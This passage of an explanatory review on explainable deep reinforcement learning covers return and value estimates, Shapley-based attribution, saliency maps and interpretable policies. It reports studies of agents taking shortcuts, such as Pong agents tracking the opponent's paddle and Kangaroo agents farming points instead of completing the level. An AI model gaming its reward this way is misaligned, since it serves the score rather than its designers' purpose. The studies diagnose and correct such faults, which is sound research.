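# Explaining the behaviour of deep reinforcement learning agents: why it matters and which components are interpretable by design

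## How a deep reinforcement learning agent decides, and what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts, without being shown the correct actions. Engineers have trained agents this way to play Go and StarCraft II and to control robots, and researchers are developing others to plan medical treatment. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network holds what the agent has learned. People can watch such an agent and add up its score, but they cannot read its reasons from the network, because the network's output depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to recover those reasons, or to build agents whose workings people can follow from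 the start. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreement on how to classify them.

### States, actions and returns

The *state* is the information the agent has about its surroundings at a given moment. It consists of *features*, measurable properties such as a vehicle's speed or a patient's blood pressure. In each state the agent takes an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may specify one action or give a probability to each. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, calls the policy the core of the agent because the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour.

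Training aims at the *return*, the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and not at the next reward. Designers usually discount rewards that come later:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, if it arrives after 15 steps, and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

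The *value function* gives the return an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows its policy. A state may give no immediate reward and still have a high value, because states with high rewards tend to follow it. The Q function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. An agent with an accurate Q function can compare the expected returns of the available actions and choose the action with the highest.

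In a small example using Murphy's numbers, an agent stands at a fork in a maze, with a reward of 1 at the exit. The left path takes 15 steps and the right path 17, so the true Q values are 0.86 and 0.84. Suppose that partway through training the agent estimates 0.82 for left and 0.84 for right, so it goes right. It has to try left occasionally to find the mistake, which is why training methods make the agent act at random a small share of the time. On one such trial it goes left, receives no reward yet, and arrives in a state with an estimated value of 0.87, which is 0.86 when discounted by one step. Q-learning, a common training method, moves the old estimate part of the way towards 0.86. If it moves halfway, the estimate for left rises from 0.82 to 0.84, about the same as the estimate for right. A second trial raises it to 0.85, and from then on the agent goes left.

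The agent goes left because 0.85 is more than 0.84, but those two numbers don't show that the left path is shorter. To explain the choice, a person has to find out what produced them. Some policies turn the estimates into probabilities and pick an action at random accordingly, so chance is part of the reason for any given action. In one of Murphy's examples, estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 lead to the action with the higher estimate only 55 per cent of the time.

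When there are few states, the agent can keep its estimates in a table with one row per state. The table soon becomes too large as the number of states grows. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, report about 175,000 states for the game Minesweeper on a grid of only four squares by four, and there are far too many possible camera images to list in a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and computes its output afresh each time. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two prominent designs. A deep Q-network outputs an estimated return for every action, while proximal policy optimization trains a network that outputs the action probabilities directly. Such a network can respond to states the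 agent has never encountered, but it has no separate row to inspect for each state, and each weight contributes to the output for many states.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation may be about. *Behaviour* is the choice of an action in a state. An *outcome* is a measurable consequence of behaviour, and they focus on the expected return. A *prediction* is an estimate of an outcome by the agent or an outside observer.

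The main example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. Following the arrows, the car turns right at the ten-mile junction and left at the two-mile junction, then arrives. It loses 1 point for every turn and gains 10 for arriving, without discounting. The left road at the ten-mile junction is the same length as the right one. A wrong turn at the two-mile junction takes the car off the map and ends the episode.

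| | Ten-mile junction | Two-mile junction |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the sign | right | left |
| Return after that turn | 8 | 9 |
| Return after the opposite turn | 8 | −1 |
| Average return if the car guesses | 8 | 4 |

At the ten-mile junction the sign accounts for the car's behaviour, since without it the car would turn right only half the time, but it does not affect the return, which is 8 either way. The framework divides credit among features by a rule from game theory, and the sign gets zero credit for the return at this junction. At the two-mile junction the sign gets 5 points, the gap between 9 and 4. Prediction is different, because the sign can change an observer's estimate of the return even if the car's policy does not use distances. An observer who does not know where the car is would estimate 8.5, the mean of 8 and 9. Reading "10 miles" lowers the estimate to 8, and reading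 "2 miles" raises it to 9.

According to Beechey and colleagues, several earlier studies attributed the agent's value estimate to features. Tic-tac-toe shows why it is a mistake to treat such attributions as explanations of behaviour. A perfect player draws every game against a perfect opponent, so the expected return is zero in every state. Suppose the opponent threatens to complete a line and the agent must block. An explanation of the prediction gives every square a score of zero. This is correct, since no square changes the forecast of a draw, but it is useless for understanding why the agent played where it did. An explanation of the outcome gives most credit to the opponent's two marks, because they prompt the block that averts a loss.

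### Why sequences are harder to explain than pictures

A single decision by an agent resembles image classification. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that in both cases a black box takes in many features and gives one output. Researchers have therefore borrowed tools from image classification, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affected the output.

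Unlike a classifier, an agent makes decisions whose effects unfold over time. A classifier trains on pictures with correct labels, so a person can check whether an answer is right before asking for the reason. An agent has only rewards, and in many tasks the reward is zero in almost every state. Without correct labels, it is hard to tell whether an odd-looking action is an error or serves a reward forty steps away. An agent's actions also change the states it meets next, whereas a classifier's answers don't change the pictures in its dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the reasons why training is difficult in deep reinforcement learning, since the data depend on one another and exploration affects what the agent observes. It also matters for explanation, because the agent's own earlier actions are part of the reason it is in its present state.

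Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a grid in which an agent must pick up a key of any colour and open the matching lock. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small risk of a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, several reasons can be true at once: it picked up the blue key earlier and so needs the blue lock, the blue lock is to the right, and the quick way there crosses ice, which the agent's policy accepts because it favours speed over safety. A saliency map of the current picture can show none of these reasons, because it relates the action only to what is in view. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that explanations of agents need to include goals, plans and outside events as well as features.

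A policy without memory computes its action from the current state alone, while some agents also use a running summary of the past. Without memory, having picked up the blue key can affect the agent's action only if the current state includes the fact that the agent has the key. The distant lock affects the action only through the weights learned in training. The claim that the agent "is heading for the blue lock" is therefore a hypothesis about its policy, which we could test by moving the lock and watching whether the agent changes course.

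### One action or the whole policy

After an accident, an investigator wants to know why the agent took one action in one state. A hospital or ministry deciding whether to use the agent wants to know how it behaves across the states it is likely to meet. Researchers call explanations of a single action *local* and explanations of a whole policy *global*. Saulières adds an intermediate kind, which explains a particular stretch of interaction between the agent and its environment.

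Averaging many local explanations does not give a global explanation of an agent's behaviour. Beechey and colleagues proved that a feature's average contribution to the probability of any given action is exactly zero over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. In the car example, the sign raises the probability of a right turn from one half to one at the ten-mile junction and lowers it from one half to zero at the two-mile junction. These contributions cancel in the average, even though the sign determines every turn the car makes.

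One global approach is to show people a few important moments. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Gajcin and Dusparic describe, ranks each state by the gap between the highest and lowest Q values among its actions, because a state matters more if a wrong move there would greatly reduce the return. The car's ten-mile junction would score 0 and its two-mile junction 10. A summary built this way is good at showing where the agent could fail badly, but it leaves out choices that make no difference to the return, even if a passenger would want to know about them. Another approach, distillation, trains a second, simpler model, often a decision tree, to copy the agent's actions, so that people can read the copy instead. In one experiment with a Mario game, deeper trees earned more reward but produced longer chains of conditions that were harder to follow.

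A distilled tree is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method produces after training. An *inherently interpretable* component needs no such account, because a person can follow the computation that produces the action.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Any post-hoc explanation may be untrue of the agent. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it matches what produced the action. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines *plausibility*, a different property, as coherence with human reasoning and understanding. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still miss the computations behind a language model's output.

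*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent's actions may not be enough for a language model to identify its strategy. Simulated rescue workers moved through a grid of rooms under different policies. A *rescue* policy cleared rubble as soon as it appeared, and a *search* policy explored every room before clearing any. In some states, both policies choose the same move and differ only in the next one. The researchers asked GPT-4, a language model, to explain such moves. Given only a description of the task, or that description and a sample of the agent's states and actions, GPT-4 explained the moves as part of a rescue. When the agent was following the search policy, GPT-4 identified the strategy in none of 20 cases. Given rules from a decision tree distilled from the agent, it identified the strategy in 18 of 20, but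 named the agent's specific goal in only 7. The researchers knew the true reasons for the moves because the policies were hand-written, whereas a neural network's reasons are not available for comparison.

The 29 participants in the same study could not reliably detect invented details. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, yet they rated it at least as highly as the competing explanation because it could have been true of some other agent.

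Zhang and colleagues still defend post-hoc explanations. They argue that people get by with rough accounts of one another and of their pets, and that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. They have some evidence, since participants predicted the agent's next move better with the tree-based explanations than with none. But those explanations were tied to the agent's actual behaviour. When GPT-4 had only the sample of states and actions, it predicted the searching agent's next move correctly in 1 of 20 ambiguous cases. An explanation that is only plausible fails where two policies would act differently, which is where users most need it to be accurate.

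Saliency maps have had similar problems. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used these maps for agents that play Atari games and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommended using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour, not to explain it. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) then compared several kinds of map using computational tests, including tests of whether the pixels that a map marks as most relevant influence the agent's decision. The paper describes this as the first known comparison of its kind for deep reinforcement learning.

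According to Cheng and colleagues, the usual test today is to remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and see whether the agent's performance drops. Removing the parts marked as unimportant should change little. This test is sensible for explanations of outcomes, but it can mislead about behaviour. If the sign at the ten-mile junction is hidden, the car turns at random, but its return stays at 8. A tester who measured only lost return would reject the explanation "it turned right because of the sign", even though it is correct. To check an explanation of behaviour, the tester has to measure whether the action changes.

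## Why a high score does not show why an agent acts

Developers usually compare agents by score, meaning the average return over a set of test episodes. But two policies can earn the same score in the same tests while using different features to choose their actions. When conditions change, as they do once people put an agent to use, the features one policy uses may stop leading to the right action while the other's still do. If these claims are true, the people using an agent need to know why it acts, which the score does not show.

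An experiment in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) shows how the first three premises fit together. The environment has two hidden modes. One policy probes first to find out which mode it is in, while another skips the probe and always heads for the same goal. One mode has probability 0.9 in the first test and 0.1 in the second, and neither policy is trained further in between. Suppose, for illustration, that the right goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong goal gives 0 and probing subtracts 0.1.

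| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, then choose a goal | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Always choose the same goal | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

With these payoffs, nobody could tell the two policies apart by their scores in the first test. In the experiment, the policy without the probe also earned a high return in the first test and a much lower one in the second. The researchers then mixed policies in different proportions. How well a mixture performed in the second test depended on how strongly its behaviour responded to the probe. Its return in the first test was a poor predictor.

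The second premise needs a qualification. A difference in the grounds on which two agents act matters here only if they would choose different actions in some possible state. Two networks can have different weights and still choose the same action in every state they could ever encounter, and then the difference in weights does not affect their behaviour.

The fourth premise is true of some uses and false of others. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts changes by the part of the task they affect. In its grid world, the agent may start from a different side, obstacles that used to stand still may move, the rewards may change size, or the agent's view may shift by one square. Similar changes can happen outside the laboratory when a hospital admits a different mix of patients, a robot's joints wear, or someone knocks a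 camera. But an agent that only plays the game it trained on, under the same rules, meets none of these changes, so its score may be all anyone needs.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In the game Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen move up and down to hit a ball back and forth. The score is the number of points won minus the number lost, from −21 to 21. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of agent on Pong and eight other Atari games. One was a black-box agent that took in the last four frames of the game, and the other used a decision tree to choose actions based on named properties of objects and the distances between them. By score, both kinds played Pong better than the human reference, with the black-box agents averaging 16.4 and the tree agents 17.2, against 14.6 for the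 human and −20.7 for random play.

When the researchers read the tree, they found that the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. The researchers sampled every tenth frame from 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may even be the more dependable signal. The opponent's paddle was a *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the right action in training but stops doing so when conditions change.

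Importance maps, also called saliency maps, had not revealed the problem. For the black-box agents, they highlighted all three moving objects, which suggested that the agent was watching the ball and aiming it past the opponent. The maps correctly indicated that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they did not show what the agent used it for, and it was easy to assume a plausible explanation.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The ball and the agent's own paddle looked the same as before, but both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play.

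This test confirmed what anyone could read in the tree agents' trees, but it gives less direct evidence about the black-box agents. A screen with only one paddle is unlike anything in their training, so they might fail simply because the picture is unfamiliar. A second altered version is a better test because it keeps both paddles on the screen and freezes the opponent after each of its shots. Most black-box agents fail that test too (see the next part of this section). Together, the two tests make reliance on the opponent's paddle the most likely explanation.

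To repair the tree agents, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects the agents could use. The resulting agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the hidden opponent. In ordinary Pong they averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the faulty agents. This difference is well within the variation between runs, so no one could tell from these two scores alone which agents had the fault. Agents trained with an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either.

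Readable inputs did not prevent the shortcut. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, point out that describing a scene as a set of objects does not remove the correlation between those objects. A person still had to read the tree and judge that a Pong player should watch the ball.

An earlier example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when other researchers moved the coin, agents ran past it to the end.

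### Points without progress in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. Punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing does, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Delfosse and colleagues report that their tree agents averaged 2,777 points before any correction. That is about 91 per cent of the way from random play (52) to the human reference (3,035), yet these agents did not complete the level.

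This fault differs from the one in Pong. The agent is maximising its return as its designers asked, but the reward they chose does not match the purpose of the game. The fault appears without any change to the game, and anyone can find it by watching one episode or counting completed levels, without looking inside the agent. Kangaroo therefore supports the claim that a score can leave out something important, but not the claim that we need an explanation to discover what it is.

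Watching the agent does not show whether it knows how to climb but prefers to punch, or never learned to climb. We would expect it to act differently in each case if there were no monkeys, and researchers have since run that test.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the behaviour with an extra reward for progress towards the joey. The corrected agents completed the level every time and averaged 4,050 points.

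### Easier games, lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) examines how common faults like those of the Pong and Kangaroo agents are. The researchers built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, which works by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. They took agents trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames, and tested them without further training on 32 variations of 17 games. They compared six training methods for black-box agents and several kinds of agent that receive information about objects.

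Most of the variations make the game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. A lower score on a harder game would prove little, but an agent that does worse when the game gets easier has probably not learned what it was supposed to learn from playing.

To check that the variations really were easier, the researchers recruited 160 people online and kept the results of 128, excluding those who did not finish, stopped playing or had technical problems. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to record a score, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Average human scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games studied, mostly by a large amount. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

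The agents' results were very different. The table gives average scores on the original game and the variation for three of the methods: a deep Q-network (DQN), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
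| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. With the traffic stopped, the chicken only has to walk straight ahead, but DQN could no longer get it across. In Kangaroo, with the monkeys gone and a safe route to the joey, the agents scored almost nothing, so they had probably never learned the route up to the joey.

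To compare games with different scoring scales, Blüml and colleagues subtract a random player's score and calculate what share of the remainder an agent loses. In Pong, where random play scores about −20.6, DQN fell from 39.6 points above random to 5.6, a loss of 86 per cent, while IMPALA lost about 10 per cent. IMPALA was the most robust black-box method overall, but it lost more than half its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The tree agents from the Pong study had the smallest overall drop, about 20 per cent. Agents that receive objects instead of pixels coped well with changes of colour but mostly failed when the game's behaviour changed.

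The Pong results are good evidence for the first and third premises. A PPO agent that saw the whole screen and a PPO agent that saw only masked images of the objects both scored 18 on the original game. Against the freezing opponent, the full-screen agent scored −15 and the masked-image agent scored 12. Choosing the black-box agent with the highest original score would also have been a mistake, because IMPALA came second to last of the six methods on ordinary Pong but first by a wide margin against the freezing opponent. However, IMPALA used a different network and software set-up.

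These results call for caution because everyone in the human study played the variation last, so practice may explain some of the improvement, and there were only eight or nine people per game. In Pong, people lost heavily in both versions, and their gain of three points was small compared with the spread of their scores. Not every agent did worse on the variations, since DQN's score in StarGunner rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the researchers stopped the flying enemies from moving.

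A drop in score also shows only that an agent depended on something in the original game, not what it was. The boxing agents may have had good tactics but failed to recognise a red boxer. That is a serious weakness, but it is a different one from following the wrong paddle and would need a different repair.

All of these results come from agents that learned a single Atari game from scratch, so they provide little evidence about agents trained on many tasks. The paper's title suggests a much broader claim, though a footnote limits "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind.

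### A misleading cue in a tool-using language model

Language models trained to act with reinforcement learning can also learn shortcuts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. In one run, they put a line that looked like a web-index reference before every factual question but none of the mathematics problems. Its content had no bearing on whether a question needed a search.

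They then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the line. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems that were not in the training data, the model searched 0.9 per cent of the time without the line and 40.1 per cent with it. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent. The model could run a pointless search, ignore the results and still give the right answer, so an evaluator who checked only the answers would have had little reason to suspect anything.

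Other cues lowered accuracy more noticeably. When the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between tags, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent, so a problem would have been visible in the score.

The shortcut formed only under some conditions. The researchers varied how reliably the answer-tag cue went with search in training. On DeepMath, a harder set of problems, searches rose by 21.7 points when the link was perfect and by 11.7 points when it held 80 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent or below, the effect largely disappeared. Cues that went with the mathematics problems produced little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. The model had not improved much at the mathematics problems during training, whereas its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45 to about 75 per cent.

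Yang and colleagues conclude that a model seems to form shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well. If so, an agent could become more prone to shortcuts as its score improves. The evidence for a general rule is still thin because it comes from one small model and two tools, with a single run of 30 training steps for each condition.

To remedy this, the researchers had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. With this penalty, the cue raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on problems with the cue went up in every comparison.

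### The case for more testing instead

Someone who trusts scores can accept nearly all of this evidence and conclude that the Pong score covered too few conditions. On this view, developers should measure the return under many more conditions and pick the agent that holds up best, without investigating why it acts as it does. Researchers did, after all, expose the black-box agents by changing the test: they hid a paddle, stopped the traffic or added a line to a mathematics problem. The importance map, which was the explanation available for the black-box Pong agents, was misleading. Blüml and colleagues themselves write that altering the environment is the only way to expose shortcuts explicitly in such agents.

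Work by Dillies and colleagues gives this view some further support. Their method, COMET, tries to recover a game's rules from recordings of its internal memory. In Pong, it inferred that the opponent's speed matches the ball's, because that simple rule fits the great majority of frames. The opponent actually moves up or down depending on where the ball is. Among other corrections, Dillies and colleagues suggest testing whether altering the ball's speed changes the opponent's movement.

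In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues more generally against the claim that we should trust a computer's medical advice only if someone can justify it from causal knowledge of the body. Medicine itself often fails to meet that standard. *The Deception of Certainty*, which disputes London's conclusion, summarises the examples: doctors used aspirin and lithium for many years without knowing how they worked, and the causal theories behind some treatments turned out to be wrong. Experienced clinicians also make judgements that other people cannot inspect. London concludes that rigorous evidence that something works is more reliable than a theory of why it works. Insisting on explanations could harm patients if it led hospitals to choose a less accurate system. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*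 calls this position the "Validation View", in contrast to the "Explanation View".

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* objects to the comparison with drugs and argues that complex AI tools are more like radiography machines. Only specialists may operate these machines, because they can fail in ways that the operator has to control. The comparison with a machine seems apt for an agent that chooses a new action each time a patient's condition changes. But it does not settle the dispute, because testing can also teach an operator how a machine fails.

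How much performance an agent loses by being explainable also varies. Delfosse and colleagues report that their tree agents did at least about as well as the black-box agents on all nine games. But the researchers read the positions of objects almost perfectly from the game's memory, an advantage that an agent working from hospital records or a car's camera would not have.

The most important word in London's argument is "proven". The Pong agents had a high score in one unchanging game, which is far less than London asks of a medical system. If a careful trial has shown that an agent improves outcomes for the kinds of patients who will use it, knowing its reasons adds little to our estimate of how well it will do on average. But developers of agents that plan treatment often have no such trial and must estimate the return from past patient records. London's argument is no reason to trust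 a high score when nobody has shown that the agent will do as well in use.

### When the explanation matters more

An explanation is more useful than a score for finding faults that no one has thought to test. If a tester could alter 20 features of a state, there would be 190 pairs to try and more than a million combinations in all. Researchers had used Pong as a test for about a decade before Delfosse and colleagues read their tree and learned which feature to change. A single test then confirmed the fault. HackAtari shows that broad testing can find failures without an explanation, but only among the changes that its designers thought of. An explanation must also be faithful to the agent to help. Importance maps for Pong made the search harder because they made it seem that there was nothing to find.

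Explanations also help developers repair an agent. If they know that it follows the paddle, they know which input to remove. If they knew only that it loses to a freezing opponent, they could add freezing opponents to its training, and the agent might still follow the paddle in every other situation. The tool-use experiment shows that an explanation isn't always necessary. The penalty worked without anyone telling the model or the judge which cue to watch for, because a needless web search is easy to recognise. In ordinary Pong, however, following the paddle produced the right moves, so there was no bad behaviour to penalise.

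People are sometimes owed reasons for a decision even if the agent is accurate and conditions never change. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness in distributing scarce medical resources requires explanation. If an agent puts one patient behind another in a queue, the patient placed behind cannot tell from the agent's 95 per cent accuracy whether the reason for the decision was acceptable. More testing would make the 95 per cent figure more certain but would not show the reason.

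The score is still the better guide for choosing between agents when the task is stable and the tests cover the conditions of use, or for predicting how well an agent will do on average. An agent that will only ever play ordinary Pong can follow the opponent's paddle without harm. If a black-box agent clearly outperforms a readable one in a trial under real conditions, anyone who prefers the readable agent has to show that being able to read its reasons justifies the worse outcomes. That is easiest to show while people are developing and introducing a system, because they know least then about the conditions it will meet. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* expects the need for explanations to be high during this period.

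## What makes an agent inherently interpretable

A component of an agent is *inherently interpretable* if a person can follow the actual computation it uses to produce the action. People could read the Pong tree agents because the decision tree they were shown was the one that controlled the paddle. A decision tree distilled from a neural network is not inherently interpretable while the network still chooses the actions, but it becomes so if the developers let the tree choose them instead.

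How the developers obtained the readable policy doesn't affect whether an agent is inherently interpretable. Saulières counted 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque agent. The agent in *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019), for example, learns a decision tree directly and uses it to act.

### Replacing an agent or studying it

Developers who make a readable copy of an agent may want to replace the original or learn about it. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that researchers often fail to decide which, although the two aims need different measures. A replacement should earn a high return, while a copy for studying the original should choose the same actions, including the mistakes. *Fidelity* is the share of states in which the copy and the original agree.

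Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, report a case in which the two measures rank the models in opposite order. They fitted simple models to a deep Q-network that plays LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft softly. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78 per cent of states. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the features, did so in 73 per cent. When the copies played the game themselves, the tree earned 46 per cent of the network's return and the logistic regression 198 per cent. The logistic regression is the better choice for landing the craft but a poor guide to the network, because a copy that plays far better than the original does not show what the original does wrong.

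High fidelity doesn't guarantee a high return, because each action affects which states come next. A copy that agrees with the original 99.9 per cent of the time will still disagree about once in an episode of 1,000 steps. One wrong move can take it into states that the original never visited, where it has no examples to imitate. In a driving experiment that Bewley describes, medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, even though the largest matched the original on more than 99.9 per cent of new examples.

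Fidelity also depends on the states on which researchers measure it. Bewley questions a study that trained a tree on the states the tree itself visited and then analysed the tree to prove that the original network was stable. If the network visits other states, the proof may not apply to it.

### Working out the action by hand

The definition requires that a person can follow the computation, and researchers have proposed several ways to test this. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters to the output in a reasonable time.

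A small example comes from Mountain Car, a standard test task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up the hill. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives a policy for this task that computes three scores from the car's position *p* and velocity *v* and takes the action with the highest score. The last two columns show the scores near the bottom of the valley, at *p* = −0.5.

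| Action | Score | Rolling left (*v* = −0.02) | Rolling right (*v* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575 | 0.71 | −0.53 |
| No push | −0.205*p* + 22.592*v* − 0.630 | −0.98 | −0.08 |
| Push right | −0.763*p* + 8.237*v* + 0.054 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The car pushes in whichever direction it is already rolling. Anyone with a calculator can check this, and a few more trials would show where the pattern stops holding.

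Lipton points out that simulatability can mean the effort of working out a single action or the effort of taking in the whole model. These can be very different for a decision tree, because each decision follows only one path from the top of the tree to a leaf, the end point that names an action. Lipton also describes a separate property, *decomposability*, which requires every input, parameter and step to have a plain meaning, as a test such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" does.

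Several studies have timed people as they worked out which action an agent would take. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants traced the decisions of a tree, a list of rules and a neural network in five states each. The network's weights had to be simplified to make the arithmetic manageable. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), participants worked out a tree's outputs more accurately and much faster than a network's.

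How interpretable an agent is depends partly on who is reading. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study with 231 participants, who on average predicted an agent's decisions better from a tree than from a text description. Participants with little experience of computing did better with the text. There is also no standard test of interpretability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions, while another study it describes measured how far people's estimates were from the model's output.

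### Measuring without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements a computer could make instead. They used the time a policy takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working it out by hand, and the policy's size in bytes for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every operation written out in sequence, as in the Mountain Car example. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements whatever their size, which contradicts earlier evidence that larger trees are harder for people to understand.

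One study produced about 40,000 policies by training simple models to imitate neural networks. The models were weighted sums, decision trees, trees that combine several features in each test, and very small neural networks. Trees were simpler than networks when measured by computing time, but a network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

No type of model was best across tasks. A small network gave the best balance of return and simplicity in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. Simpler policies did not always get lower returns. In LunarLander, the researchers could simplify the policy up to a point without lowering the return, and in Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Pong's state had 20 features, while that of Seaquest, another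 Atari game, had 180, and none of the simple policies solved Seaquest.

The Seaquest result leaves open whether a readable policy exists for the game, since only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games and no tree had more than 128 decision nodes. The proxies also need more support. They rank types of model much as earlier user studies did, but nobody tested whether people found these particular policies easy to follow. Replacing the car's position and velocity with two numbers of unknown meaning would make a policy harder to understand without changing its computing time or size.

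### Large trees, nameless inputs and opaque encoders

A very large decision tree passes one version of Lipton's test but fails the other. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts from trees with up to 1,024 leaves. A tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but if it is evenly balanced, each decision uses only 10. An investigator could trace within minutes how the agent chose an action that led to an accident. A hospital that wanted to understand the agent's general behaviour would have to read the whole tree, which is hardly easier than studying a network.

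Ringer and Tokic shrink their trees by removing the branches that the agent uses least. They check the return after each cut, because some rarely used branches are crucial. In a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, where 200 points counts as solving the task, the full tree averaged 237 points and a tree with only 32 leaves averaged 206. Small changes in size had a large effect on the score, and trees with 29 to 33 leaves averaged anywhere from 168 to 206. For a simulated walking robot, even the largest tree earned less than half the network's return, 1,815 against 3,917.

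Shortening a tree only for display doesn't make the agent more interpretable. Qian and colleagues print their trees with three levels so that people can read them, but they report returns from the full trees. A reader of the printed tree therefore sees only a summary of the policy that earned those returns.

A short formula can be just as uninformative if its inputs have no names. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues used a neural network to turn the last four frames into 16 numbers and then fitted a weighted sum to them. In one state the calculation is

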